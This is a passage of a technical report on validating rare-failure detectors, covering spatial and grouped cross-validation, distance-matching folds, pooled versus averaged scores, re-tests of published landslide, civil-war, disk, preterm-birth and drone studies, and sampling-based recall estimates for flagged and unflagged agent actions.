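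The two studies disagree less than their titles and conclusions suggest, because they estimated different errors. Wadoux and colleagues wanted the error on the rest of the same map, whereas Mahoney and colleagues wanted the error on new landscapes, after training their random forests on every cell of the old one. The random-fold figure of 0.44 would have been about right for a few cells missing at random from a landscape.

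Mahoney and colleagues accept this distinction and don't expect their results to carry over to map accuracy. Wadoux and colleagues object that nobody has explained what it means to validate a mapping model rather than a map. This is a fair criticism of studies that produce one map and report its accuracy. But a model's error on other landscapes created by the same process is well defined, and it is closer to what someone needs to know before using a landslide detector after the next earthquake.

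### How clustered the sample is

de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), a team of five that included all four researchers from the Amazon study, looked more closely at clustered samples in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*. They used maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth and drew 100 samples of about 5,000 points under each of five designs. One was random and one was evenly spaced. In a moderately clustered design, half of the points came from 20 of 100 zones, and in a strongly clustered one, 90% came from ten zones. The last design copied the layout of a real dataset from central Africa, which left most of the map without any points.

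For the random and evenly spaced samples, random folds nearly always estimated the error to within 10% of its true value, while blocked folds overstated it in all 100 samples. In the design with large gaps, random folds strongly understated the error. Blocked folds came closest, though they still slightly understated it for biomass.

Random folds gave optimistic estimates in that last result because they tested the model only in regions where it had plenty of training data. Autocorrelation between neighbouring errors can't explain the optimism, because in the biomass example that de Bruin and colleagues show for the gapped design, the model's errors had almost no spatial correlation left within the sampled area. This supports Wadoux and colleagues' view that the main problem is an unrepresentative sample, but it also shows that random folds can fail badly when nobody can collect a better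 sample.

To correct for uneven sampling, De Bruin and colleagues kept the random folds but weighted each squared error in inverse proportion to the local density of points. An error in a region with ten times as many points per square kilometre therefore counts a tenth as much. This reduced the bias for clustered samples without gaps, but substantial bias remained under strong clustering. The method can't correct for areas without sample points, because there are no errors there to weight.

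Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for map validation*, found a similar pattern in two simulations. Plain leave-one-out worked if the autocorrelation range was short, or if the sample was random and the model only had to predict within the sampled area. Buffered leave-one-out gave realistic error estimates for new areas but generally overstated the error within the sampled area. They proposed nearest neighbour distance matching, which adjusts between the two.

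### Matching distances

Nearest-neighbour distance matching (NNDM) is designed to make the test exactly as hard as the real task, using distance as the measure of difficulty. It compares two sets of distances: those from each place on the map to the nearest training point, and those from each test point to the nearest point used to train the model during cross-validation.

The documentation of the R package CAST describes NNDM as a greedy algorithm, meaning that it makes the best change available at each step without looking ahead. It works as follows:

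1. Start with plain leave-one-out, so that each test point has all the other points as its training set.
2. Take the shortest distance from a test point to its nearest training point. Calculate the share of test points that have a training point within that distance, and the same share for places on the map.
3. If the share is higher for the test points, the test is too easy at that distance. Remove the nearest training point from that test point's training set.
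4. Repeat with the next shortest distance until the two sets of distances match as closely as possible.

The user can limit the matching to distances below a chosen value, according to RDocumentation. Another implementation, *spatial_nndm_cv*, stops removing points when a minimum share of the data remains, even if the test points are still too close to the training points.

NNDM trains one model per point, which is slow. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, introduced a version with k folds. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, it cut the time for assigning folds and training models from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. Its steps are:

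1. Test whether the training points are closer to each other than places on the map are to the training points. If there is no significant sign of this, use random folds and stop.
2. Otherwise, group the training points by their coordinates into q clusters. Do this for 100 values of q, from k up to the number of points.
3. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds. The algorithm orders the clusters along the direction in which the points are most spread out and puts neighbouring clusters in different folds.
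4. For each set of folds, calculate how far its test distances are from the distances on the map.
5. Choose the set of folds with the smallest difference.

The folds resemble spatial blocks when there are few clusters, and random folds when there are as many clusters as points. The difference in step 4 is the Wasserstein statistic, the area between the two cumulative distance curves. For two lists of the same length, it equals the average gap between their sorted values. Suppose four places on the map are 1, 3, 5 and 7 km from the nearest training point. Random folds give test distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2 km, so the statistic is (0 + 2 + 3 + 5)/4 = 2.5 km. Blocks give 6, 8, 9 and 9 km, for a statistic of 4 km. The algorithm would choose folds that give 2, 3, 4 and 7 km, because they reduce the statistic to 0.5 km.

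Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM on an artificial variable for the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points, five sampling patterns and 100 runs of each. Its error estimates were reasonably reliable for every pattern. Across many possible sets of folds, the Wasserstein statistic explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was from the true RMSE.

When they repeated the test with de Bruin and colleagues' European biomass data, it explained only 28%. For the most strongly clustered samples, both kNNDM and spatial folds gave estimates that were too optimistic. Distance is an imperfect measure of how hard a place is to predict, because a place can be close to the training data on the map but have quite different soil or climate.

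### Whether matching settles the dispute

In May 2026, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* proposed making this idea the general rule. Linnenbrink and Meyer, who helped develop kNNDM, wrote it with Nowosad. They argue that filling in a well-sampled map and predicting for a new region are opposite ends of a continuum, and that most real tasks lie in between. They recommend measuring where a task lies and then choosing folds, or weighting the errors, to match it, which they call prediction-domain adaptive evaluation.

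To test the proposal, they reproduced the Amazon experiment with four kinds of sample: random, biased towards some areas, clustered, and confined to a region separate from the one to be mapped. Over 100 runs of each, kNNDM was reliable for the first three. For the fourth, every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, was too optimistic because no choice of folds could recreate conditions that were absent from the training data.

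They therefore recommend limiting both the map and its accuracy estimate to the model's area of applicability, where the features differ from the training data no more than they did in cross-validation. The estimates were closer to the true accuracy within this area. This is less useful for detecting failures, because someone still has to decide what to do about the slopes outside the area, where the detector may miss the most failures.

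The proposal resolves the disagreement over random and spatial folds. Each side had shown that the other's method fails on certain tasks, and both failures occur because the distances between test and training data differ from those in the model's intended use. The proposal also removes the dilemma that Wadoux and colleagues described, because it does not aim to make the test data independent of the training data. Instead, the test should require extrapolation if the model will have to extrapolate in use.

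According to the proposal itself, only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate and all forms of cross-validation are approximations, so the method doesn't replace such a sample. It also doesn't settle how to measure difficulty. Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating Challenges in Spatial Machine Learning*, write that it is still unclear whether testers should match distances on the map or distances between features.

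Linnenbrink and colleagues also say that kNNDM can't be used if the prediction area is unknown before training, and that its estimate may no longer hold if the area changes. A company that monitors AI agents can't list next year's incidents, so it can't match its folds to them. This is another reason to report recall separately for familiar and new incidents.

### When the mapped event is rare

These simulations don't show how the methods behave with rare failures. Linnenbrink and colleagues say that kNNDM still needs testing on classification, among other problems. The algorithm also treats all training points alike, though nearly all the points in a detector's training data are harmless. Recall depends on the distance from a new failure to the nearest known failure, which nobody can measure before the new failures occur.

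Rare failures also make probability samples harder to use, because a random sample must be large to include enough of them. Sampling suspicious cases more heavily and weighting the results can reduce the sample size needed, but many testers will still have to rely on cross-validation.

When failures come from only a few incidents, some grouped folds may contain no failures. Suppose that all the failures come from ten incidents, and the tester assigns each incident at random to one of ten folds. A given fold has no failures with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so on average three or four of the ten folds have none. Recall in those folds is zero divided by zero. Depending on the software, this may produce an error, count as zero or exclude the fold from the average without warning.

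The opposite problem is a fold that contains most of the failures. When the tester holds it out, the detector has few failures left to learn from, so its recall will be lower than that of the final detector, which trains on all the data.

Stratified folds prevent both problems when cases are independent, but Mahoney and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious how to stratify whole groups with mixed outcomes. A simple approach is to sort the clusters by number of failures, from most to fewest, and put each one in the fold with the fewest failures so far. This evens out the counts as far as the clusters allow. But it can also put neighbouring areas in different folds, so a spatial test may still need a buffer. The tester should still count the failures in every training and test set before looking at a score. The *cv_nndm* function in blockCV, another R package, includes a table of these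 counts in its output.

### Pooled and averaged scores

There are two ways to combine the folds. The tester can add up the hits, misses and false alarms from all folds and calculate one score, or calculate a score for each fold and average them. With rare failures, the results can be far apart:

| Fold | Failures | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
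| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Pooled | 20 | 12 | 15 | 60% | 44% | 0.51 |
| Average of folds 1 to 3 | | | | 83% | 67% | 0.72 |

The detector caught 12 of 20 failures (60%), but its average recall across folds 1 to 3 is 83%, because the four failures in folds 2 and 3 together get twice the weight of the 16 in fold 1. Leaving out fold 4 also excludes a third of the false alarms.

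Forman and Scholz showed in 2010 that researchers and software packages were calculating F1 under cross-validation in several incompatible ways. In their experiments, every method except pooling the counts before calculating F1 was biased, especially with highly imbalanced classes. Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, also recommend pooling the predictions for kNNDM, because its folds can differ in size and it matches distances across all the folds together.

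Averaging may also explain an odd result in the table from Mahoney and colleagues, where buffered leave-one-out gave an even lower error than random folds. They describe cross-validation as averaging a score over the folds. With one point per fold, each fold's RMSE is the size of that point's error, and the average of these is lower than the pooled RMSE, by about 20% if the errors are normally distributed. If they calculated the error this way, part of the apparent optimism came from the averaging rather than the buffer.

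Pooling isn't always better, because each fold has its own detector and their scores may be on different scales. Suppose one detector gives a failure 0.9 and a harmless case 0.7, while another gives a failure 0.6 and a harmless case 0.4. Both rank their own cases perfectly, so the average ROC area is 1. If the tester pools the scores, the second failure ranks below the first harmless case, and the area drops to 0.75. The average is the better measure of how well each detector ranks cases. The pooled figure is more relevant if the operator plans to use one fixed threshold for all the detectors.

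An average over incidents can also be useful, since it gives recall for a typical incident instead of a typical failure. To get it, the tester should calculate recall for each incident rather than for each fold, because a fold is an arbitrary collection of incidents.

### The cost of larger blocks

Larger blocks and buffers reduce copying from neighbours, but they quickly reduce the number of failures left for training. In Mahoney and colleagues' setting with nine blocks and a 24% buffer, testing the middle block removes about 61% of the map from training. If 40 failures were spread evenly across the map, about 16 would remain for training and four or five would be in the test block. Recall could then drop because the training data are farther away or because they contain too few failures. To separate these causes, the tester can train another detector on a random sample drawn without the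 buffer, with the same number of failures and harmless cases, and compare the two detectors' recall on the same block.

Large blocks also make the uncertainty harder to estimate, because a cluster bootstrap has fewer blocks to resample, even though the dataset contains the same failures. Anglin's correction for a small number of clusters divides the effective sample size by about 1.2 when 16 blocks contain failures, and by about 2.6 when only four do.

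Smaller blocks would give a narrower interval, but it would be too narrow if landslides in adjacent blocks share a cause. A tester whose failures all come from three or four areas can't solve this problem by choosing different folds.

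## Published results re-tested with grouped splits

The true error is unknown for real data, so a re-test can only show how much a score changes when the tester changes the split or corrects a mistake. Most re-tests report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on prevalence but does depend on which harmless cases the tester chose. Landslide researchers usually choose these cases by hand or by sampling.

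### Landslides in Peru and Norway

*Random Cross-Validation Produces Biased Assessment of Machine Learning Performance* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares random folds with spatial folds, made by clustering the points' coordinates, using 1,460 mapped landslides from 16,955 square kilometres of southern Peru. Kumar and colleagues trained seven types of model on 24 features, such as elevation, geology and distance to faults. Random folds gave scores 6% to 18% higher than spatial folds. The ROC area was 0.90 with random folds and 0.83 with spatial folds for a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a place by the labels of the most similar training points, and 0.92 and 0.86 for C5.0, a decision-tree method. Where the article defines the ROC area, it prints the formula for accuracy, presumably by mistake. The researchers picked the non-landslide points in mapping software, so the scores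 don't describe performance at the natural prevalence of landslides.

The gap was small for logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which can only draw a straight boundary between the classes. It was larger for nearest neighbours, support vector machines, random forests and C5.0, which can fit small pockets of similar points. The neural network also had a small gap. Tuning had set its size to 1, which in R's standard package means a single hidden unit, so it was probably little more flexible than logistic regression.

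Random folds also favoured a more local nearest-neighbour model, with 27 neighbours as the best setting, compared with 241 under spatial folds. Random forests, C5.0 and support vector machines still performed slightly better than the other models under both kinds of fold, so the large gaps between their random-fold and spatial-fold results were no reason to reject them.

Kumar and colleagues then kept only a tenth of the data. The nearest-neighbour model scored 0.83 with random folds and 0.80 with spatial ones, so its gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. The gap for C5.0 shrank from 0.06 to 0.04. Copying from neighbours would produce this pattern, because each test point has closer neighbours when the data are dense. The gap grew as the models received more features, perhaps because a longer list of smoothly varying features identifies a location more precisely.

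Rüther, Haualand and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial machine learning modelling reveals that soil indicators and tree type best explain ...*, found much larger gaps. They studied 571 landslides that Storm Hans triggered in southern Norway in August 2023. For comparison, they drew 571,000 random points, kept the 5,710 that most resembled the landslides in elevation, slope and relative rainfall, and picked 571 of those. Half the points are therefore landslides, and the other half are harder to distinguish from them than ordinary terrain would be.

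They trained 32 models, all based on gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Half also had a location term, a smooth surface that raises the predicted risk near known landslides. The table shows the areas under the ROC curve from nested cross-validation, for all points and for the 773 points in forest.

| Folds | Trees only, all points | With location term, all points | Trees only, forest | With location term, forest |
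|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Small blocks | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Spatial clusters | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Large blocks | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Each figure is an average over four or five test folds. Under spatial splits, the standard deviation between folds was as high as 0.13, so differences of a few hundredths between those rows mean little. The drop from random folds to large blocks is larger, between 0.20 and 0.33.

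The location term raised the score slightly under random folds but lowered it in large blocks. Most test points in a large block are far from any known landslide, so the term's surface provides little information about them. The trees probably also learned less about terrain, because the surface had already accounted for about 70% of the variance during training.

The other 16 models used simple cross-validation, which uses the same folds to choose a model's settings and to calculate its reported score. Nested cross-validation instead calculates the score on an outer fold that was not used to choose the settings. The simple score was higher than the nested test score in eight of the 16 pairs, lower in seven and equal in one. On average it was only 0.005 higher, although reusing the folds should make it optimistic. Choosing settings on the test folds affected the scores far less than how the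 researchers drew the folds, at least with a search over 54 combinations of settings and more than 700 points.

The folds also affected which features seemed to matter. In the trees-only model with random folds, bedrock type and total rainfall ranked highest. In the model with a location term and small blocks, the top two were how directly a slope faces north and its elevation. Rüther and colleagues suspect that bedrock and rainfall partly stood in for location in the trees-only model, though they accept that the location term may hide real effects.

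### Thirty thousand pixels from 25 landslides

Quiroz (2026), in *Multi-scale spatial validation and probability calibration of pixel-based landslide susceptibility modeling*, trained a random forest on 30,000 map pixels from northern Peru, each 10 metres wide. Half were landslide pixels, but they came from only 25 landslides. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.91 with spatial blocks 600 metres wide, 0.90 with 750 metres and 0.85 with 900 metres. With blocks of 1,200 metres or more, some folds contained only one class, and Quiroz left those folds out of the average. The study did not include a random split, so it does not show how far the score would fall from a random-split score.

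Quiroz chose 900-metre blocks because they are much wider than the landslides' average diameter of about 393 metres. However, a circle of that diameter placed at random on a 900-metre grid crosses a grid line 68% of the time, and the largest landslide covers 82.6 hectares, more than an entire 81-hectare block. Many landslides therefore probably had pixels in both training and test data, so even the score of 0.85 may be optimistic for new landslides. Assigning whole landslides to folds would prevent this, although recall estimated from 25 landslides would be very uncertain.

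The sampling also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Mapped landslides cover about 13% of the area but make up half of the sample. To avoid mislabelled pixels, Quiroz excluded non-landslide pixels within 300 metres of a landslide, which removed many of the slopes that are hardest to classify.

### Civil wars

Muchlinski and colleagues reported in 2016 that a random forest predicted the onset of civil wars with a ROC area of 0.94, well above two of the three logistic regressions they compared it with. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, corrected an error in the analysis and got 0.64 for the random forest and 0.68 for the best logistic regression.

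The error came from filling in missing data, not from random splits, so a grouped split would not have prevented it. Muchlinski and colleagues had a separate test set of 896 rows from after 2000, with 19 onsets, but more than 95% of its values were missing, and 70 of the 90 features were blank in every row. They filled the gaps with a program that processed the training and test data together and used the outcome as an input. The filled-in values therefore contained information about whether a war had started, and the forest learned from it.

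A 2019 paper by Wang used the same filled-in data with random folds, so Kapoor and Narayanan could first correct how the missing values were filled in and then change the split. Each of the 6,363 rows covers one country in one year, and 116 of them (1.8%) are onsets. Nobody had balanced the classes. For the time-ordered test, Kapoor and Narayanan trained the models on years before 1988 and tested them on later years.

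| Model | As published | Corrected, random folds | Corrected, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

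Filling in the data correctly lowered the three tree-based models' scores by 0.12 to 0.14, and testing on later years lowered them by another 0.05 or 0.06. On the later years, the scores of the three logistic regressions either barely changed or improved, and all three matched or beat every tree-based model.

The drop of 0.05 or 0.06 is weak evidence by itself. The later years contain only 29 onsets, which gives a ROC area near 0.77 a standard error of about 0.05 even if the onsets are independent. The time-ordered models were also trained on fewer onsets and without military size, a feature missing from every test row. Kapoor and Narayanan show how wide the uncertainty can be in another study, in which Blair and Sambanis tested a model on 15,744 rows with 11 onsets. The ROC area was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

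### Disks and the order of time

A detector that predicts future failures should not be trained on data recorded after its test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed reviews of such errors in 17 fields. One of those reviews, by Lyu and colleagues (2021), examined how nine papers on IT operations split their data and found problems with time order in three.

Randomly splitting daily disk records almost always puts rows from the same breakdown in both the training and test data. If the ten days before each breakdown count as positive and 80% of rows go into training, each positive test row has nine other positive rows from the same breakdown. The chance that none of them is in the training data is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The detector can also learn from breakdowns that happened after the test row, for instance in disks from the same faulty batch.

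Splitting by date solves most of this, but some failures will have positive days on both sides of the cut-off. In Backblaze's figures for early 2026, about 11 disks failed per day, so any given date falls within the ten positive days of about 100 disks. The tester should therefore leave a ten-day gap between training and test data. Without the gap, the training data would also include positive labels that an operator couldn't know on the cut-off date, because they depend on which disks fail over the next ten days.

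Disks that survive past the cut-off still have rows in both the training and test sets. This suits an operator who will keep running the same disks, but estimating performance on new drive models requires a test that holds out every disk of a given drive model.

### Oversampling before splitting

Sensors on the abdomen can record the electrical activity of the uterus, and researchers have tried to predict premature births from these signals. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* used 326 recordings, of which only 51 were from preterm births and 275 were from births at term. In an earlier study, *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning* (2013), no classifier had a ROC area above 0.61 before the classes were balanced, and most had a recall of zero. The researchers therefore balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates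 artificial cases at points on the line between a real case of the rare class and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class.

SMOTE is harmless if the tester splits the data first and applies it only to the training part. If it is applied before splitting, the training data contain blends of the test cases. Balancing the 326 recordings would require 224 artificial preterm recordings, each blended from two real ones, so each real preterm recording would be used in about nine. With 80% of the data in training, about seven of the nine made from each preterm test recording would be in the training set, all labelled preterm. An artificial recording lies between the two real ones it was made from and often resembles each of them more than any other recording does. A flexible classifier can then identify the test recording as preterm from this resemblance, even if the signals contain no information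 about birth.

The test set also becomes unrealistic. About 81% of its positive cases are artificial, and half of its cases are positive, compared with 16% in the original data. Precision is therefore too high even for a classifier that guesses at random.

Vandewiele and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2021, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit them with finding some form of leakage in 21 of 24 papers. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* also concludes that studies that oversampled before splitting their data overestimated their performance. It reports a ROC area of about 0.94 with the data split first, higher than Vandewiele and colleagues reached that way, so a high score doesn't prove that there was a leak. The differences between the studies' scores don't measure how much oversampling before splitting adds, because the studies used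 different features and classifiers.

### When a recording reveals its label

*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) gives a formal account of how random splits make results too optimistic. The study is about recognising drones from their radio signals. Its classes aren't rare, but the argument applies to any data where every case in a cluster has the same label.

Researchers cut each radio recording into many short segments, and a random split puts segments of the same recording into both training and test data. If a classifier can recognise the recording, it knows the label, and its measured error is close to zero. Let R* be the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on new recordings, and R_mem the measured error of a classifier that has memorised the recordings. Then

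optimism ≈ R* − R_mem ≈ R*

A random split therefore inflates the score most when the recordings are easy to recognise and the real task is hard. If even the best classifier would be wrong on 35% of new segments, a random split can overstate its accuracy by 35 percentage points.

Shulman tested this with simulated recordings, eight per class, each with 50 segments. The recordings had 20 features. One was related to the class and allowed an accuracy of about 65% at best. The other 19 differed between recordings but were unrelated to the class.

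| Strength of recording-specific features | Random forest, random split | Random forest, grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 60% |
| 1 | 90% | 57% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 52% |
| 8 | 100% | 49% |

The gap reaches about 50 points, although the formula predicts 35. The formula assumes the classifier does as well as possible on new recordings, but this forest had learned to recognise individual recordings and did no better than guessing on new ones. So R* is better read as the minimum optimism to expect once a classifier has memorised its recordings.

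Memorising gets harder as recordings are added, but only slowly. Thomas Cover's theorem implies that a straight boundary in 19 dimensions can separate up to 19 recordings by label, whatever their labels, and has an even chance of separating 38. Shulman places the threshold near 19. The random forest isn't limited to straight boundaries, and with 64 recordings it still scored 97% under a random split, compared with 54% under a grouped split.

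On real data, Shulman's classifier had to tell two drone types apart using four recordings of each. Macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, was 0.74 with a random split and 0.46, about the level of guessing, with whole recordings held out. The reported 95% interval for the lower score, 0.44 to 0.47, is much too narrow because it comes from resampling segments as if they were independent, even though they come from only eight recordings.

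For detecting whether any drone was present, the ROC area was 0.985 under the random split and 0.978 under the grouped one. This small gap is no evidence that the classifier would work against a new background, because the dataset has only one recording without a drone. Parts of that recording had to be in both training and test data, so the classifier could still recognise it under the grouped split. Detectors of rare failures can have the same problem when all the failures come from a single incident.

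### Why some gaps are larger than others

| Data and model | Positive cases | Held out | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, nearest neighbours | 1,460 landslides | Areas | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Peru, C5.0 | 1,460 landslides | Areas | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Norway, trees only | 570 landslides | Areas | 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Norway, with location term | 570 landslides | Areas | 0.90 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
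| Civil war, AdaBoost | 116 onsets | Later years | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Civil war, best logistic regression | 116 onsets | Later years | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drone type (macro-F1) | 8 recordings, 4 per type | Recordings | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The simulated recordings give the clearest evidence that similarity within clusters matters, because Shulman varied only that similarity. The thinned data from Peru also support this. Model flexibility matters too, since in both the Peru and civil-war data the gap was larger for models that can fit small pockets of cases than for logistic regression.

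Neither factor obviously explains why the gaps are so much larger in Norway than in Peru, where the models were also flexible and the landslides also clustered. Shulman's formula suggests that one reason is how Rüther and colleagues chose their harmless points in Norway. They matched these points to the landslides on slope, elevation and relative rainfall, which are among the features most likely to work in a new area. This left the models less to learn that would carry over, so the real task became harder and recognising locations could raise their scores more. In Peru, all seven models showed what Kumar and colleagues call strong generalisation, even when the data were split into only two folds.

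A gap can also widen because the held-out cases come from a different population. Large blocks in Norway differ in bedrock and rainfall, and the causes of civil war may have changed after 1988. A model could then do worse on the held-out cases even if it had never relied on neighbouring cases.

Telling these causes apart takes extra tests. Thinning the training data, as Kumar and colleagues did, mostly affects copying, because it increases the distance to neighbours without changing the regions. Comparison with a deliberately naive model also helps. In one of the civil-war papers, Kaufman and colleagues predicted whether a war would be going on in a given year. A rule that repeated the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the models beat it once Kapoor and Narayanan had corrected them. For landslides, the equivalent would be a model that is given only coordinates.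 If it scores nearly as well as the full model under a random split, location may account for most of the full model's score.

### When the grouped split asks too much

A gap between the random-split and grouped-split scores doesn't prove leakage by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim being made is about cases with the same dependence. A model that forecasts civil wars is always applied to years after those in its training data, so it shouldn't be tested with random folds. Random folds are the right choice for a utility that has surveyed a random half of its pylons for landslide damage and wants predictions for the other half.

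The right comparison is hard to choose for the Norwegian data. The scores of 0.87 and 0.90 measure how well a model fills in the gaps between mapped landslides, which has little practical use because the researchers had already mapped the storm's landslides systematically. The score of 0.57 may not apply to the next storm either. A model trained on all the data would have examples from every part of the region, unlike the models tested on large blocks, and so could score higher, but the new storm might bring a different kind of rain, which could lower the score. Only a test on landslides from another storm could show which effect is larger.

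Rare failures make this problem worse. Kumar and colleagues warn that spatial cross-validation may be impossible when the classes are highly imbalanced and occur in different regions. If most known failures come from one valley, holding out that valley also removes most of them from the training data, so low recall there doesn't necessarily mean that the detector relies on having seen the same slopes in training.

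## Estimating misses by sampling the cases a detector let through

Once a detector is in use, most new labels come from people who review its flags. These labels give its precision but not its recall. In the running example, reviewers who check all 10,089 flagged actions find 90 dangerous ones, so precision is 0.9%. They would find the same 90 whether the detector had missed 10 dangerous actions (90% recall) or 910 (9% recall). To count the misses, someone has to look at the 989,911 actions the detector let through.

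Suppose an auditor labels 3,000 of those actions, chosen at random, and finds nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions could still be dangerous, or about 990 misses. Recall could be as low as 90 / (90 + 990), or 8%. If the auditor labels 30,000 and finds nothing dangerous, there could still be up to 99 misses, and recall could be as low as 48%. To support a recall of at least 80%, the auditor has to rule out more than about 22 misses, which takes about 132,000 labels with no dangerous actions among them.

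Even a good detector would probably fail that test. If its true recall is 90%, it misses 10 failures, and a random sample of 132,000 includes at least one of them about 76% of the time.

Clustering doesn't weaken these bounds if the auditor draws single actions at random, but it does matter if the auditor samples whole sessions, because one session may contain several misses. The bounds apply only to this log, not to later actions.

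### Recall in legal document review

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. A party to a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection of millions, and it uses a classifier to choose which ones people should read. The other side wants to know how many relevant documents the classifier discarded.

One common check is the elusion test. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant or, in this report's terms, misses divided by the sum of misses and correct passes. The tester reads a random sample of the discarded documents and accepts the result if none in the sample is relevant.

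Low elusion is easy to achieve when relevant documents are rare. A detector that flags nothing has an elusion equal to the prevalence π, which is 0.01% in the running example. For recall to be at least R, elusion must be below about π(1 − R), so the sample needed to check this grows as prevalence falls.

Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, compares the cost of this test with that of estimating recall directly. If the tester wants at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a recall below R, the elusion test needs

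n ≈ 3.7 / [π(1 − R)]

documents, or about 12/π when R is 70%. The direct method samples the whole collection until it has found about 400 relevant documents, then checks how many of those the classifier caught. This gives recall to within five percentage points but means reading about 400/π documents. At a prevalence of 1%, the two methods take about 1,200 and 40,000 documents. At 0.01%, they take 120,000 and 4 million, and the running example has only a million actions.

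Dimm nevertheless considers the elusion test useless in practice. Unless recall is above 94%, the test is more likely to reject the result than accept it, and a tester who repeats it until it passes loses the 2.5% guarantee. Calling a single borderline document irrelevant can also turn a rejection into an acceptance. Reviewers who see almost nothing but irrelevant documents may overlook the rare relevant one. Dimm therefore samples from the whole collection, so that any such oversights affect caught and missed documents alike. Auditors of agent logs could do the same by mixing flagged and unflagged actions and hiding from reviewers which were flagged.

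Dimm's own test decides in stages whether a classifier's recall is above or below 75%. The tester first samples until 25 relevant documents have turned up. The classifier passes if it caught at least 24 of them and fails if it caught 14 or fewer. Otherwise the tester continues to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400 relevant documents, with narrower limits each time. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2.5% when true recall is below 70% or above 80%. If true recall is 90%, the test needs about 50 relevant documents on average instead of 400. At a prevalence of 0.01%, finding those 50 still means reading about 500,000 documents.

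### Why small samples make recall look high

When people sample the flagged and unflagged cases separately, they estimate recall as

recall = F / (F + M)

where F is the estimated number of failures among the flagged cases and M the number among the unflagged ones. Each is the size of the group multiplied by the share of failures in its sample.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, shows that this estimate of recall tends to be too high. In one example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, 3,000 of them relevant, so true recall is 25%. If the tester samples 100 documents from each group, the estimates average 31%.

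The bias comes from the small number of relevant documents in the second sample. Suppose the first sample gives the correct figure of 1,000. Three relevant documents in the second sample then give an estimated recall of 25%, two give 33% and one gives 50%. If there are none, which happens about 5% of the time, the estimate is 100%. Webber points out that the bias gives people who evaluate their own work a perverse incentive to take small samples.

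Webber found that here, too, the normal approximation often produced intervals that contained the true recall less frequently than they should. The method he recommends starts with a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each group, given what the sample contained. It then draws many pairs of numbers, one from each distribution, calculates recall for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the auditor with 3,000 clean labels, a similar calculation gives an interval for recall from about 10% to 100%.

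### When to stop looking

In many legal reviews, software ranks the documents, people read from the top, and the software updates the ranking as they go. A common rule for deciding when to stop uses a random sample of relevant documents labelled in advance. The reviewers stop once they have found the target share of that sample.

Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that this rule ends reviews too early on average, because it stops the first time a noisy estimate reaches the target. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of 10 relevant documents, average recall at stopping is about 45%. A developer who lowers a detector's threshold until it catches 45 of 50 sampled failures makes the same mistake, and average recall at that threshold is 45/51, or 88%, rather than 90%.

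Their certification rule asks for a few more finds. At the point where true recall is t, the review has found each document in the sample with probability t. If the sample contains r relevant documents, the rule waits until the review has found j of them, where j is the smallest number for which

P(at least j successes in r tries, each with probability t) ≤ 5%

For a recall target of 70%, a review with a sample of 10 must find all 10 before it stops, since a review at 70% recall would do so only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). With a sample of 100, it must find 78. Both sample sizes give the same guarantee, but the review stops at an average recall of 91% with the small sample and 77% with the large one, so reviewers with the small sample read far past the target. Lewis and colleagues found that a larger sample takes more work at the start but nearly always reduces the total work.

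### Weighting cases by their chance of selection

An auditor who draws a probability sample doesn't have to give every unflagged case the same chance of selection. Each sampled case counts for one divided by its chance, so a case with a one-in-100 chance stands for 100 cases:

estimated misses = sum of 1/c over the misses found

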